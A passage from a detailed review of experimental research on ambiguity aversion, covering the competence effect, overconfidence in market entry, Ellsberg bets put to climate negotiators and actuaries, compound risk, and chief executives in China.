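| | Judged less than 50% likely | Judged at least 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Low knowledge | 36% | 58% |
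| High knowledge | 61% | 69% |

Knowledge mattered most for long shots, where it raised the share by 25 percentage points. People were willing to bet on an unlikely outcome if they thought they understood the field.

Heath and Tversky then recruited 23 students who rated themselves strong in politics and weak in football, or the reverse. Each student ranked sets of three bets, one on politics, one on football and one on a lottery, all with the same stated chance of winning.

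| Bet | Ranked first | Would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Own prediction, strong field | 56% | 60% |
| Lottery | 21% | 69% |
| Own prediction, weak field | 23% | 64% |

The students did worst on the bets they liked most. They were right less often than they expected in both fields, and this overconfidence was greater in the field they knew better. The same preference did less harm to the convention volunteers, whose own forecasts would have won 78% of the time, compared with 80% for the lotteries.

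All these results depend on the probabilities that people stated. If someone believes a forecast is 85% likely to be right but says 75%, the matched lottery offers only a 75% chance of winning, so they would prefer the forecast even if feeling competent had no effect on their choice. Heath and Tversky reply that people's stated confidence in familiar fields was too high, but this is not decisive, because a stated probability can be above the true chance and still below what the person believes.

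Their last experiment avoids the problem by not asking for probabilities. They asked 68 students to put a cash value on bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some students valued a bet that the air distance between New York and San Francisco is more than 2,500 miles, and others valued a bet that it is less. Students also valued bets on the distance between Beijing and Bangkok, with 3,000 miles as the dividing line. Whatever students believe about a distance, the probabilities of the two opposite statements add up to 1, so the average value of the two bets should be about the same for a familiar distance as for an unfamiliar one.

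Across 12 pairs of topics, one familiar and one unfamiliar, students valued bets on the familiar topics at $7.12 on average and bets on the unfamiliar ones at $5.96, a difference of nearly 20%. They valued the familiar bets more in 11 of the 12 pairs. For example, students at Stanford valued a bet on either side of a question about campus housing at Stanford more highly than a bet on either side of the same question about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas.

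However, the same students valued a coin toss for $15 at $7.00, almost exactly as much as a familiar bet. So the experiment that best rules out differences in belief shows that people avoid bets on unfamiliar topics, but gives little evidence that they prefer bets on familiar topics to bets with known odds. Evidence for that preference has to come from the lottery experiments or later work.

Heath and Tversky raised the same objection about beliefs against other researchers' studies, which had described an insurance risk with a stated probability, told some participants that the estimate was uncertain, and treated any difference in their answers as an attitude to ambiguity. Heath and Tversky gave 126 people such a case, in which a product had an estimated 1% chance of being defective, and asked where they expected a revised estimate to fall. When the case described the original estimate as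 precise, 45% expected the revised estimate to be above 1%, compared with 75% when it described the original as uncertain. A higher premium for the uncertain risk could therefore simply reflect a belief that the loss is more likely, which is much less of a concern in experiments with coloured balls.

### Comparative ignorance

In 1995, Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed that people avoid ambiguity mostly when they are made to feel ignorant by comparing the bet with one they understand better, or themselves with people who know more. They called this the comparative ignorance hypothesis. In their best-known experiment, students said how much they would pay for a bet with a $100 prize. Those who priced bets on both a bag with known odds and a bag with unknown odds offered about $24 for the first and $15 for the second. Those who priced only one of the bets offered about $18, whichever it was.

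Later tests supported only a weaker version of this claim. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin (2001) found that presenting the two bets separately shrank the gap in price but did not remove it. Comparison therefore seems to strengthen ambiguity aversion without being its only cause.

This affects how far the ball-draw results apply elsewhere. Measuring a matching probability always requires people to compare an ambiguous bet with one with known odds, and aversion is strongest under those conditions. A founder considering a single venture may never make that comparison. In the experiment with air distances, each student valued familiar and unfamiliar topics together, so some of the discount on unfamiliar topics may also come from the contrast.

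### Competence, control and the origin of the ambiguity

Unlike someone playing a lottery, a person betting on their own skill feels competent, has some control over the result, and faces odds that are vague because they depend on that person's ability. In *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments with students to find out which of these differences matters.

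In the first study, 47 students imagined choosing between a lottery with a 70% chance of winning $100 and a pop-culture quiz in which they had to answer every question correctly. A computer would pick one of two sets of questions. About half of students could answer all of one set, and 90% could answer all of the other. This made the chance of winning the quiz vague for a reason unrelated to the player. Students in this population thought they knew more than average about pop culture, so both confidence and competence should have favoured the quiz, but 70% of them chose the lottery.

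In the next experiment, 153 students took ten short tests and received invented results that averaged 60%. They then chose one of three games for a real prize of $5:

| Game | Chose it for themselves | Chose it for someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Chance game, 48% to 73% chance of winning | 15% | 23% |
| One question from each test | 58% | 56% |
| Questions drawn unevenly from the tests | 26% | 22% |

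To win either quiz, students had to answer 60% of the questions correctly. They mostly preferred skill to chance, but within the skill games they preferred the less ambiguous one. The right-hand column separates competence from control by showing choices made for another person with the same test results. Students had no control over that person's performance, but they still mostly chose skill. However, the experimenters had told students that their chances in the even quiz were high, so some may have chosen it over the chance game because they expected to win more often.

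The last experiment made the opponent ambiguous. After a spelling task, 250 students could choose a chance game or one of two skill games, in which they sometimes had to beat either the previous participant's score or the average score of all previous participants. Of the 157 who chose a skill game, 109 preferred to face the group average. Klein and colleagues treat this as ambiguity aversion, since one unknown person's score is harder to guess than an average. Students' beliefs about their own skill could also explain it, because a student who expects to do somewhat better than average will probably beat the average but might lose to a strong individual. Students who expected higher scores were more likely to choose a skill game. The experiment did not show a preference for skill over chance, since 63% chose a skill game and random picks among the three games would have given 67%.

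The experiments show a limit to the competence effect. People accept vague odds when the vagueness is about their own ability, but feeling competent doesn't make them accept every other unknown in the same task. In the first two experiments, the extra uncertainty came from a computer's random choice. This is close to a compound risk, so the results might not apply to deeper kinds of ignorance.

### Measuring source preference

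Economists now usually describe the competence effect as one kind of source preference. A source of uncertainty is a group of events with the same origin, such as the temperature in one city or a person's score on one test. People have a source preference if they would rather bet on one source than another when they judge the events equally likely. In 2011, Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues published a way to measure source preferences without asking anyone to state a probability. *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior When Betting on Oneself* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Gutierrez, 2024) applied this method to bets on people's own test results.

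The researchers first measure beliefs, according to the manuscript of that study, *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* (2022). They look for a score s at which the person is indifferent between two bets, one paying €100 if their score is below s and the other paying €100 if it is s or higher. Both bets are ambiguous and come from the same source, so any liking or dislike of that source should affect them equally. An indifferent person must therefore think that each bet is 50% likely to pay. Splitting each half in the same way gives events that the person believes are 25% likely, and so on.

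The researchers then ask for the matching probability m of each event and compare it with the person's belief P. One participant thought there was a 50% chance that she had answered at least 40% of the questions correctly, but found a bet on this as good as one with a known 62% chance of winning, so she was ambiguity seeking by 12 percentage points. Plotting m against P for several events gives the aversion index b and the insensitivity index a for that source. Repeating this for another source shows which of the two the person prefers. For sources unrelated to people's own performance, the 2011 study found differences in aversion but not in insensitivity.

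The stock-index method from the first section gets the same two indexes by making beliefs cancel out. Here the researchers wanted to measure beliefs so that they could compare them with actual performance. To do this, they had to assume that people are as happy to bet on doing badly as on doing well. That assumption may not hold, since students in Heath and Tversky's quiz avoided betting against their own answers. But a reluctance to bet on failure would raise the score at which a person became indifferent, so the method would overstate confidence and understate ambiguity seeking. It therefore could not produce a false finding of ambiguity seeking.

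### Overconfidence and ambiguity seeking

Overconfidence is a mistaken belief and ambiguity seeking is a taste, but either can make people bet too much on themselves. Let t be the true chance of success. Then

m − t = (P − t) + (m − P).

The left side shows how much more willing the person is to bet than the true odds justify. The first bracket is the error in belief and the second is the attitude to ambiguity. Three imaginary people, each with a true chance of 40%, can illustrate the problem:

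| | Belief (P) | Matching probability (m) | Error in belief | Ambiguity attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, ambiguity neutral | 0.55 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Accurate, ambiguity seeking | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Underconfident, strongly ambiguity seeking | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.10 | +0.25 |

All three would bet on themselves rather than take a known 50% chance, and an observer who saw only that choice would call them all overconfident. But if they learned that their true chance was 40%, only the overconfident one should become more cautious, and the underconfident one might bet even more.

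Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Gutierrez found a mild version of the last case. They gave 58 students 50 questions from a standard reasoning test, then measured their beliefs about their scores and their willingness to bet on them. Ten participants from a larger pool played one of their choices for real money. The students' average belief about their score was 50.1%, below the actual average of 55.4%. Because they were ambiguity seeking, their bets implied a higher expected score of 54.7%, so a researcher who assumed ambiguity neutrality would have concluded that they judged themselves well. When students thought a score 50% likely, they treated a bet on it like a bet with a known 69% chance of winning. By the aversion index, 83% were ambiguity seeking about their score and 78% about their rank among other people.

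These figures are far from those in the Dutch and American surveys, where matching probabilities for drawn balls at even odds averaged below 50%. But the gap may have many causes, since the experiments involved different people, so the researchers ran a second study online that included an unknown urn. They randomly assigned participants to an easy or a hard version of the test and analysed 289 who had understood the instructions. Rank here means the percentage of other people whom a participant equalled or beat, so ties can raise the average above 50%.

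| | Average belief | Actual average | Aversion index (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, score | 72% | 84% | −0.21 |
| Easy test, rank | 70% | 60% | −0.22 |
| Hard test, score | 42% | 21% | −0.09 |
| Hard test, rank | 47% | 58% | −0.06 |

Beliefs followed a pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect. On the hard test, people greatly overestimated their scores but thought they ranked lower than they did, apparently because they did not realise how badly others had done. On the easy test, they underestimated their scores and thought they ranked higher than they did. Whether a group is overconfident can therefore depend on whether the researcher asks about scores or ranks.

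Ambiguity attitudes changed with difficulty as well. About 61% of participants were ambiguity averse about the urn at even odds, as in most earlier experiments. With the easy test, more than three quarters were more favourable toward bets on their own score and rank than toward the urn. With the hard test, the difference was much smaller, and for rank it was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.083). Most people who thought they had a 75% chance of reaching a given rank on the hard test were ambiguity averse about betting on it. Whether people like betting on themselves seems to depend on whether they feel the task is going well, which fits the competence hypothesis.

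People also responded less to differences in likelihood when they bet on their own performance than when they bet on the urn. Insensitivity can therefore vary with the source of uncertainty, contrary to what the 2011 comparison had suggested. This weaker response helps to explain why the preference was strongest for unlikely results. On the easy test, participants treated a score they thought 25% likely as if it had a known 50% chance.

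In all four groups the error in belief was larger than the effect of ambiguity attitude, which was typically between about a fifth and a third of the size of the error. Participants were betting on a test they had already taken, so their result was already fixed, though they did not know it. The researchers warn that attitudes might differ when nobody can know the answer yet.

### Contests and market entry

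Entrepreneurs start more businesses than seem able to survive, and they are optimistic about their own. Grieco and Hogarth (2004), in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*, cite a survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs in which 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, while only 39% gave similar businesses odds that high. The usual explanation is overconfidence, and much of the experimental support comes from a game that Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published in 1999. Players decided at the same time whether to enter a market with limited room. Entrants' earnings depended on their rank, which was set by a skill test in some rounds and by chance in others. More players entered when rank depended on skill. Players forecast the number of competitors fairly well, so Camerer and Lovallo concluded that they overrated their own skill.

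But skill rounds also differ from chance rounds in ambiguity. Players know their odds when a random draw determines their rank, but not when skill does. Grieco and Hogarth therefore suggested that people enter because they like ambiguity about their own competence.

To test this, they gave 60 students in Barcelona a 20-question quiz that was either easy or hard. Eight students left before the betting stage, in which they could lose money. The others made six choices between a gamble with an even chance of winning and one whose chance of winning depended on their rank in the quiz. A control group made the same choices but was told only that the second gamble's odds were unknown. Students betting on their rank chose the ambiguous gamble 47% of the time, compared with 33% in the control group. Overconfidence did not seem to matter. Students who took the hard quiz overestimated their scores by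 2.4 questions and those who took the easy one underestimated theirs by 1.8, but the two groups made similar choices. Across individuals, the correlation between overconfidence and choosing the ambiguous gamble was 0.17 and not significant.

The gap between 47% and 33% supports a competence effect, but the study does not show that overconfidence is unimportant. Grieco and Hogarth measured confidence about scores, while the bets depended on ranks, and the hard-easy effect can raise one kind of confidence while lowering the other. Cain, Moore and Haran found in *Making sense of overconfidence in market entry* that confidence in one's absolute skill did not drive entry into different markets. One would therefore expect a weak link between confidence about scores and betting even if beliefs about rivals mattered a great deal.

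It is also unclear whether the students were seeking ambiguity. After the experiment, their estimates of their own ranks implied an average 58% chance of winning. An ambiguity-neutral person with that belief would usually prefer the bet on rank to an even gamble, but the students chose it slightly less than half the time. This comparison is rough because the sums at stake differed in some of the choices. Beliefs clearly mattered once students learned their scores. Those who had taken the hard quiz and done worse than they thought went from choosing the bet on rank 3.2 times out of six to 1.7, while those who had taken the easy quiz went from 2.6 to 3.8. They reacted this way even though a raw score is weak evidence of rank when everyone has taken the same quiz.

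In *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry*, Gutierrez, Åstebro and Obloj (2020) manipulated how confident participants were in their skills, then observed whether they entered contests that depended on skill or on chance. This isolates the effect of confidence, because the more confident participants don't also differ from the others in some unmeasured taste. Raising confidence increased entry into skill-based contests but not chance-based ones, which is good evidence that overconfidence causes some excess entry. But participants were also ambiguity seeking in skill-based contests, whatever their level of confidence, and this raised entry further.

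Gutierrez found that, among 227 participants, a preference for ambiguity accounted for 36% of the difference in entry between skill-based and chance-based markets (Todesco, *For Love of Ambiguity Entrepreneurs Kiss Toads That Will Never Become Princes*, an account of the research from Bocconi University). Overconfidence is the obvious candidate to explain the remaining 64%, but a study that attributed the whole difference to it would exaggerate its role by more than half. In an entry experiment outside the laboratory, Zempléni found that telling people their own chance of success, based on their skill, discouraged some of the weaker ones from entering. This suggests that they had overrated themselves, and that accurate information can reduce excess entry even if it doesn't change people's preference for ambiguity.

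Confidence from one task might also affect how people treat uncertainty that has nothing to do with their skill. Shyti (2013), in *Overconfidence and Entrepreneurial Choice under Ambiguity*, tested this with 40 executives on an entrepreneurship course in Paris. They took an easy, medium or hard trivia quiz and received high, average or low marks to match. Later that day they chose between investments with a known chance of success and investments whose chance lay somewhere in a range. Their choices imply that executives with high marks treated a range from 25% to 75% like a known chance of about 52%, while those with average marks treated it like 48%. This difference is consistent with a small effect of confidence, but executives with low marks were close to neutral, when they should have been the most averse to ambiguity. With only about 13 people in each group, the differences may be noise.

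## Ellsberg bets offered to climate negotiators and actuaries

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public. People who deal with uncertainty at work might respond differently, either because they are used to it or because they are better at calculating with it. Two research teams with some members in common tested this by offering Ellsberg bets at a conference for climate negotiators and another for actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. The bets were on balls and cards, so knowing about climate or insurance gave no advantage.

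### Four urns at the Paris climate conference

For *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 volunteers from 49 countries at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Forty-three were negotiators for their governments, including three heads of delegation. The other 37 had access to only some of the negotiations, and most came from non-governmental organisations or research.

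For each of four urns, participants bet on red or black and could win €50 if a ball of that colour was drawn. The known urn held 50 balls of each colour. The coin-toss urn held 100 balls of a single colour, chosen by tossing a fair coin. This is a compound risk, meaning a bet with two or more chance stages whose probabilities are all known. For the experts' urn, participants knew neither the mix nor the number of balls, but they were given the opinions of two experts with excellent track records. One thought all the balls were red, and the other thought all were black. The unknown urn was Ellsberg's, with 100 balls in an undisclosed mix of red and black.

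Participants compared the known urn with each of the other three, and could choose either urn in a pair or say they were indifferent. Someone with no reason to favour one colour or one expert should think every urn offers an even chance. Berger and Bosetti also ran the experiment with 189 students in Milan, for prizes of €15.

| Compared with the known urn | Averse | Neutral | Seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
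| Coin toss, Paris | 30.0% | 51.3% | 18.8% |
| Coin toss, students | 17.5% | 70.9% | 11.6% |
| Conflicting experts, Paris | 51.3% | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| Conflicting experts, students | 62.4% | 31.2% | 6.3% |
| Unknown mix, Paris | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Unknown mix, students | 70.4% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

In Paris, 57.5% of participants avoided the unknown urn, almost four times as many as preferred it. They were less averse than the students, but their rate of aversion was between the American and Dutch figures for a similar choice (52.4% and 68.3%). Negotiators were similar to the other participants. About 70% of negotiators had some preference between the known and unknown urns, compared with 76% of the others, although these figures combine people who avoided the unknown urn with people who preferred it.

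The experts' urn is the closest of the four to an official's work. As in the coin-toss urn, the balls are either all red or all black, as far as anyone can tell, but nobody knows how likely each expert is to be right. Of the Paris participants, 51.3% avoided the experts' urn and only 30.0% avoided the coin toss, so many of them did not give each expert a probability of one half. Of the 41 people who avoided the experts' urn, 34 also avoided the unknown one. Any participants who trusted one expert more than the other could bet on that expert's colour, which would have made the urn more attractive, so the table, if anything, understates the aversion to conflicting experts.

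These choices show which urn people preferred but not how strongly. The stakes were also low, because only one in 50 participants played for money, which made an even chance of €50 worth about 50 cents on average. Berger and Bosetti reply that earlier research found similar answers whether experimenters paid everyone or only a few, and that busy people who agree to take part are probably motivated anyway. The answers give this some support, since only 4.4% of the Paris participants gave the oddest combination (aversion to one kind of uncertainty, indifference to another and a preference for the third), compared with 10.1% of the students. Random payment can also hide ambiguity aversion, because people who treat all their decisions as a single problem can hedge. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports that about half of the ambiguity-averse people in its experiment treated their decisions this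 way. The Paris participants had little room to hedge, because each ambiguous urn appeared in only one choice.

### Temperature forecasts at the same conference

Before the bets, the interviewers asked about global warming. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, analysed the answers of 217 people at the conference, more than half of them negotiators. Participants gave probabilities for four ranges of warming by 2100, assuming that countries kept their existing pledges. The median probability of staying below 2°C was 8%, although the conference went on to adopt a goal of "well below 2°C". (Only 18% of participants gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest.)

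Participants then saw what 30 climate models predicted for one emissions path and estimated the probabilities again for that path. Unless they had private information about the models, the sensible answer was to repeat the forecasts. About 19% did so almost exactly and 61% moved toward them, but 18% did not change their estimates. On average, the new estimates were closer to participants' earlier estimates than to the models' forecasts (a distance of 0.21 against 0.32, where 0 means identical). Business students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a simulated negotiation started from similar estimates and ended closer to the models' forecasts.

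Negotiators stayed further from the forecasts than the other participants did. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to depart from their countries' official positions, or that some participants doubted the emissions path instead of taking it as given. Participants who saw a dot for every model, which showed how much the models disagreed, moved closer to the forecasts than those who saw only an average and a range.

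This experiment measured beliefs, not attitudes to ambiguity, but it is relevant to predicting officials' decisions because officials may keep using their own probabilities even when scientists can supply estimates.

### Card decks at a congress of actuaries

If ambiguity aversion came from difficulty with probabilities, actuaries should have very little of it. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, 2023) tested 84 actuaries at an international congress in Berlin in 2018 and 125 social science students in Milan. The actuaries averaged 13 years of relevant work experience, and 90% held at least a master's degree.

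Participants bet on the colour of a card from each of six decks. One held equal numbers of red and black cards, and another held 100 cards in an unknown mix. The other four involved two stages. In the easier version, the deck was either all red or all black. In the harder version, it was either 25% or 75% red, so the draw was also uncertain. Participants faced each version twice, once knowing that the two possible decks were equally likely and once not knowing how likely each was.

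The experimenters found the cash value of each bet by asking people to choose between the bet and a series of sure amounts. They then calculated a premium:

premium = (value of known deck − value of other deck) / (larger of the two values)

Someone who values a bet on the known deck at €80 and a bet on the unknown one at €64 has a premium of 16/80, or 20%. A negative premium means the person prefers the unknown deck.

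| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds, all one colour | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| Known odds, 25% or 75% red | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| Unknown odds, all one colour | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| Unknown odds, 25% or 75% red | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Unknown mix of 100 cards | 19.0% | 19.1% |

Students and actuaries both valued the unknown mix less than the known deck, by almost the same amount. Complexity bothered the students much more than the actuaries. The groups differed most on the harder compound risk, which students valued at 13.6% less than the known deck and actuaries at only 2.3% less. The actuaries' discount is not significantly different from zero after correction for the number of tests.

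The actuaries could win €200 and the students €20, to allow for the difference in income. Only one in ten actuaries played for money, while every student did, so a 50% chance of the prize was worth €10 on average in both groups.

Bosetti writes in *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else* that the two groups have exactly the same level of aversion. Their averages do match, but individuals seem to have differed more. Of the 74 actuaries left after excluding ten who gave inconsistent answers in at least one list, only 35 valued any of the three ambiguous decks differently from the known one, compared with 96 of about 112 students. Roughly half of the actuaries were therefore neutral on this measure, and the others must have disliked ambiguity about twice as much as the group average suggests. Professional training may make some people neutral and leave others strongly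 averse. Alternatively, some actuaries may have hurried and given the same answers for every deck, which would also make them look neutral.

### Compound risk and the charge of irrationality

Both experiments included compound risks because of a dispute over whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake. The dispute matters for policy advice because, as Berger and Bosetti point out, economic models that allow for ambiguity aversion recommend larger cuts in emissions when the climate's response is uncertain. Officials have reason to follow such advice if the aversion is a considered preference, but they would presumably rather correct their arithmetic if that is the cause.

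The case for a mistake starts from the idea that people treat an unknown urn as a compound risk, in which one chance event sets the mix and another picks the ball. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, and every number of red balls from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The chance of drawing red is

(0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1)/11 = 5.5/11 = 0.5.

Someone who combines the two stages in this way should value the urn the same as one with five balls of each colour. People who don't combine them may value it less, even though every probability is known. This failure could also explain why people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn.

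*Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) tested this with 142 people at the University of British Columbia. They named the lowest prices at which they would sell bets on four urns: a known one, an unknown one, the one in the calculation above, and one equally likely to be all red or all black. Of the 114 people who priced the known and unknown urns differently, 113 also did not give the same price to all three urns with known probabilities. Of the 28 who were neutral toward ambiguity, 22 priced those three urns the same. Halevy concluded that failure to combine the stages "is the underlying factor of the Ellsberg paradox".

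Halevy's method probably exaggerates the link between ambiguity aversion and being unable to combine the stages of a compound risk. Participants set prices by moving a lever, and Halevy counted two prices as equal only if they matched exactly. Someone who meant to price all four urns the same, but set the lever slightly too high for the known one, would count as both ambiguity averse and unable to combine the stages. People also disliked ambiguity somewhat more than compound risk. For a $2 prize, the average price was $1.06 for the known urn, $0.93 and $0.95 for the compound risks, and $0.88 for the unknown urn.

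People who combine the stages correctly and still care about ambiguity would be the best evidence against Halevy's conclusion. The table shows how many people were ambiguity averse or seeking, and how many of them were neutral toward compound risk.

| Sample | Not neutral toward ambiguity | Of these, neutral toward compound risk |
|---|---|---|
| Halevy | 114 | 1 (1%) |
| Berger and Bosetti, negotiators | 30 | 7 (23%) |
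| Berger and Bosetti, others in Paris | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Berger and Bosetti, students | 150 | 102 (68%) |
| Aydogan and colleagues, actuaries | 35 | 15 (43%) |
| Aydogan and colleagues, students | 96 | 19 (20%) |

Halevy's result looks extreme beside the others, but some of the variation between studies comes from differences in their tests. Berger and Bosetti used only the coin-toss urn, the easiest kind of compound risk. The other two studies also included a harder kind, which probably explains why the two groups of students in Milan had such different results.

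Berger and Bosetti conclude that ambiguity aversion among policymakers is not necessarily due to irrational behaviour. Their whole sample supports this, but the evidence for the negotiators is much thinner because it rests on seven people. Only 35% of the negotiators were neutral toward the coin toss, compared with 70% of the other participants. The researchers think this is likely because fewer negotiators came from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and more of them did poorly on a measure of how closely their temperature estimates followed the scientific forecasts. That measure is meant to capture skill with numbers, but a negotiator who kept to an official position would also score badly. Of the 27 participants from outside the OECD who cared about ambiguity, only four were neutral toward the coin toss.

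A comparison between groups is more persuasive. About 74% of participants from OECD countries were neutral toward the coin toss, against 28% of those from other countries. If failing to combine the stages were the main cause of ambiguity attitudes, the OECD group should also have been much more neutral toward ambiguity, but 71% of them were not neutral, compared with 75% of the others. People who followed the scientific forecasts closely were also more likely than the rest to be neutral toward the coin toss, but no more likely to be neutral toward ambiguity.

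The actuaries provide the clearest evidence. Students who disliked the harder compound risk also tended to dislike the unknown deck (a correlation of 0.48), but among actuaries the correlation was only 0.11. Noisy answers can make a real correlation look weaker, so Aydogan and colleagues also used a method that corrects for noise. The corrected correlation was 0.92 for students and 0.06 for actuaries. So Halevy may have been roughly right about students and wrong to generalise. *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) had already reported a milder version of this difference in Paris. Almost a quarter of the participants who handled compound risk correctly still cared about ambiguity, and all of these were students at an elite engineering school.

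### Other grounds for calling it a mistake

A preference can be unreasonable even if the person holding it is good at arithmetic. One common defence of ambiguity aversion is that an unknown urn is riskier than a known one. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that this is wrong if risk means the variance of the payoff. Let r be the unknown chance of winning a prize x, with an average of p over all the possibilities. The variance has two parts, one from the draw and one from not knowing r:

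E[r(1 − r)]·x² + Var(r)·x² = p(1 − p)·x².

The right-hand side contains only the average. In Paris, the risk in the known urn comes entirely from the draw and the risk in the coin-toss urn entirely from not knowing the mix, but the standard deviation is €25 for both. It is also €25 for the unknown urn if a person thinks that urn offers an even chance on average. Whelan therefore concludes that ambiguity aversion doesn't fit a rational evaluation based on mean and variance. This conclusion assumes that the person has an average to calculate, but defenders of ambiguity aversion, such as the economist Itzhak Gilboa, think that a reasonable person may lack the information needed to settle on one.

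Gilboa and several co-authors have proposed a different test, in which a choice is subjectively rational if nobody can convince the person that it is wrong. Savage would have passed, because he stood by his choices in Ellsberg's problem. Critics reply that ambiguity aversion can harm people in ways they may not notice. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, for example, argue that it can lead people to avoid useful information. Neither conference experiment explained the contradiction to participants and let them choose again, so it isn't clear how many officials or actuaries would pass Gilboa's test. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) offers some evidence from other participants, who partly misunderstood the task. Clarifying it moved their choices toward what models of ambiguity aversion predict.

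People may also avoid ambiguous bets because they are wary of betting against someone who knows more. In a typical Ellsberg experiment, the experimenter could know the mix of colours. Chen and Schonger, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, found that participants preferred the ambiguous bet when nobody knew the odds. If this explanation is right, ambiguity aversion is a sensible habit that people apply too widely, and it might disappear when everyone is equally ignorant, as with a new technology. However, participants in Kocher and colleagues' German study still showed aversion at even odds, as measured by matching probabilities, even though the experimenters did not know the mix.

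The standard models may not describe these choices at all. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) argues that these models are probably not the best explanation even for Ellsberg's original problem. It cites an experiment by Yang and Yao in which 27% to 52% of participants, depending on the treatment, made choices that neither Savage's theory nor the classical models of ambiguity aversion allow.

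But people do not seem to be more confused under ambiguity than under risk. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three outcomes. Participants knew that one outcome had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the others. Their choices were about as consistent as those of people who knew all three probabilities. On average, participants were mildly ambiguity averse. A model of ambiguity attitudes was the better fit for 43% of them, and a model with fixed probabilities was the better fit for 45%. The best model therefore depends on the person, as the results for actuaries also suggest.

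### Small prizes and even odds

The results from Paris and Berlin may not extend to larger decisions. Volunteers at a conference may differ from colleagues who were too busy to take part, and the sample includes especially few heads of delegation. The prizes of €50 or €200 were also trivial compared with the stakes of a climate treaty. Participants bet alone and for themselves, whereas a negotiator acts for a government and has to justify the outcome.

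Both experiments were also limited to bets on gains at about even odds. Aydogan and colleagues note that their experiment did not cover unlikely wins, where ambiguity seeking is common. Neither experiment measured likelihood insensitivity.

Two imaginary officials show why this matters. One has the same indexes as the person in the first section's worked example (0.1 for aversion and 0.4 for insensitivity). The other is equally averse but has an insensitivity index of only 0.05. Their matching probabilities are:

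| Insensitivity index | Ambiguous 50% chance | Ambiguous 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 7% |

Both would avoid the unknown urn, but only the first would choose an ambiguous one-in-ten chance over a known one. The Paris and Berlin experiments could not have distinguished between them.

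## Paid experiments with chief executives, founders and managers

Founders of companies stake their own money on uncertain outcomes, which climate negotiators and actuaries rarely do in their work, and economists have long expected founders to be unusual for that reason. Frank Knight thought of the entrepreneur as the person who bears uncertainty that nobody can measure. In 1979, Richard Kihlstrom and Jean-Jacques Laffont proposed that the least risk-averse people start firms and everyone else works for them.

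*Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) lists three earlier comparisons, all of which found that entrepreneurs, or students inclined to become entrepreneurs, accepted ambiguity more readily than others. But the largest had only 126 participants, none used a random sample, and two relied on questionnaires.

### Chief executives in the Yangzi delta

Holm and colleagues picked firms at random from official registers in seven cities of China's Yangzi delta. About a quarter of the chief executives they invited agreed to take part, 700 in all. Every firm had at least ten employees and three years in business, and the average firm had 130 employees. Most of the executives (78%) had founded or co-founded their firm. The control group was 200 people of similar age and sex from household registers in the same region.

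Each participant did four tasks, one each on risk, ambiguity, competition and trust. Each task was a series of ten choices in which option B became more attractive compared with option A. The last two columns show the average row at which participants switched from A to B.

| Task | Option A | Option B | Executives | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, two lotteries | ¥300 or ¥240 | ¥580 or ¥15; in both lotteries the chance of the larger prize rises from 10% to 100% | 5.98 | 5.77 |
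| Risk, sure amount | A sure amount, falling from ¥360 to ¥90 | ¥580 or ¥15, with the chance of ¥580 rising from 10% to 100% | 5.86 | 5.30 |
| Full ambiguity | The same sure amounts | ¥580 or ¥15, chances unknown | 6.25 | 6.11 |
| Partial ambiguity | The same sure amounts | ¥580 or ¥15, each at least 25% likely | 6.22 | 6.28 |
| Competition, one rival | ¥50 falling to ¥5 for each correct quiz answer | ¥50 an answer for the winner, ¥5 for the loser | 6.21 | 6.39 |
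| Competition, three rivals | The same | The same, against three others | 6.10 | 6.76 |
| Trust | A stranger decides whether you get ¥580 or ¥15 | A lottery decides, with the chance of ¥580 rising from 0% to 90% | 5.10 | 4.79 |

In the trust task, the stranger received ¥50 for choosing the outcome that was good for the participant and ¥55 for choosing the bad one, so being kind cost the stranger only ¥5.

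Each participant was paid for one randomly chosen task. The average payment was ¥289 (about $42) for 25 minutes, which was roughly half a day's income for the median executive and about four days' income for the median control, who earned about an eighth as much. If larger stakes relative to income make people more careful, the controls should have looked more cautious than the executives, but they didn't.

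The two groups had almost the same attitude to ambiguity. When the chances were completely unknown, executives switched from the sure amount to the bet at about ¥203, and controls at about ¥207. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, executives are unlikely to have valued the bet at over about ¥9 more than controls did.

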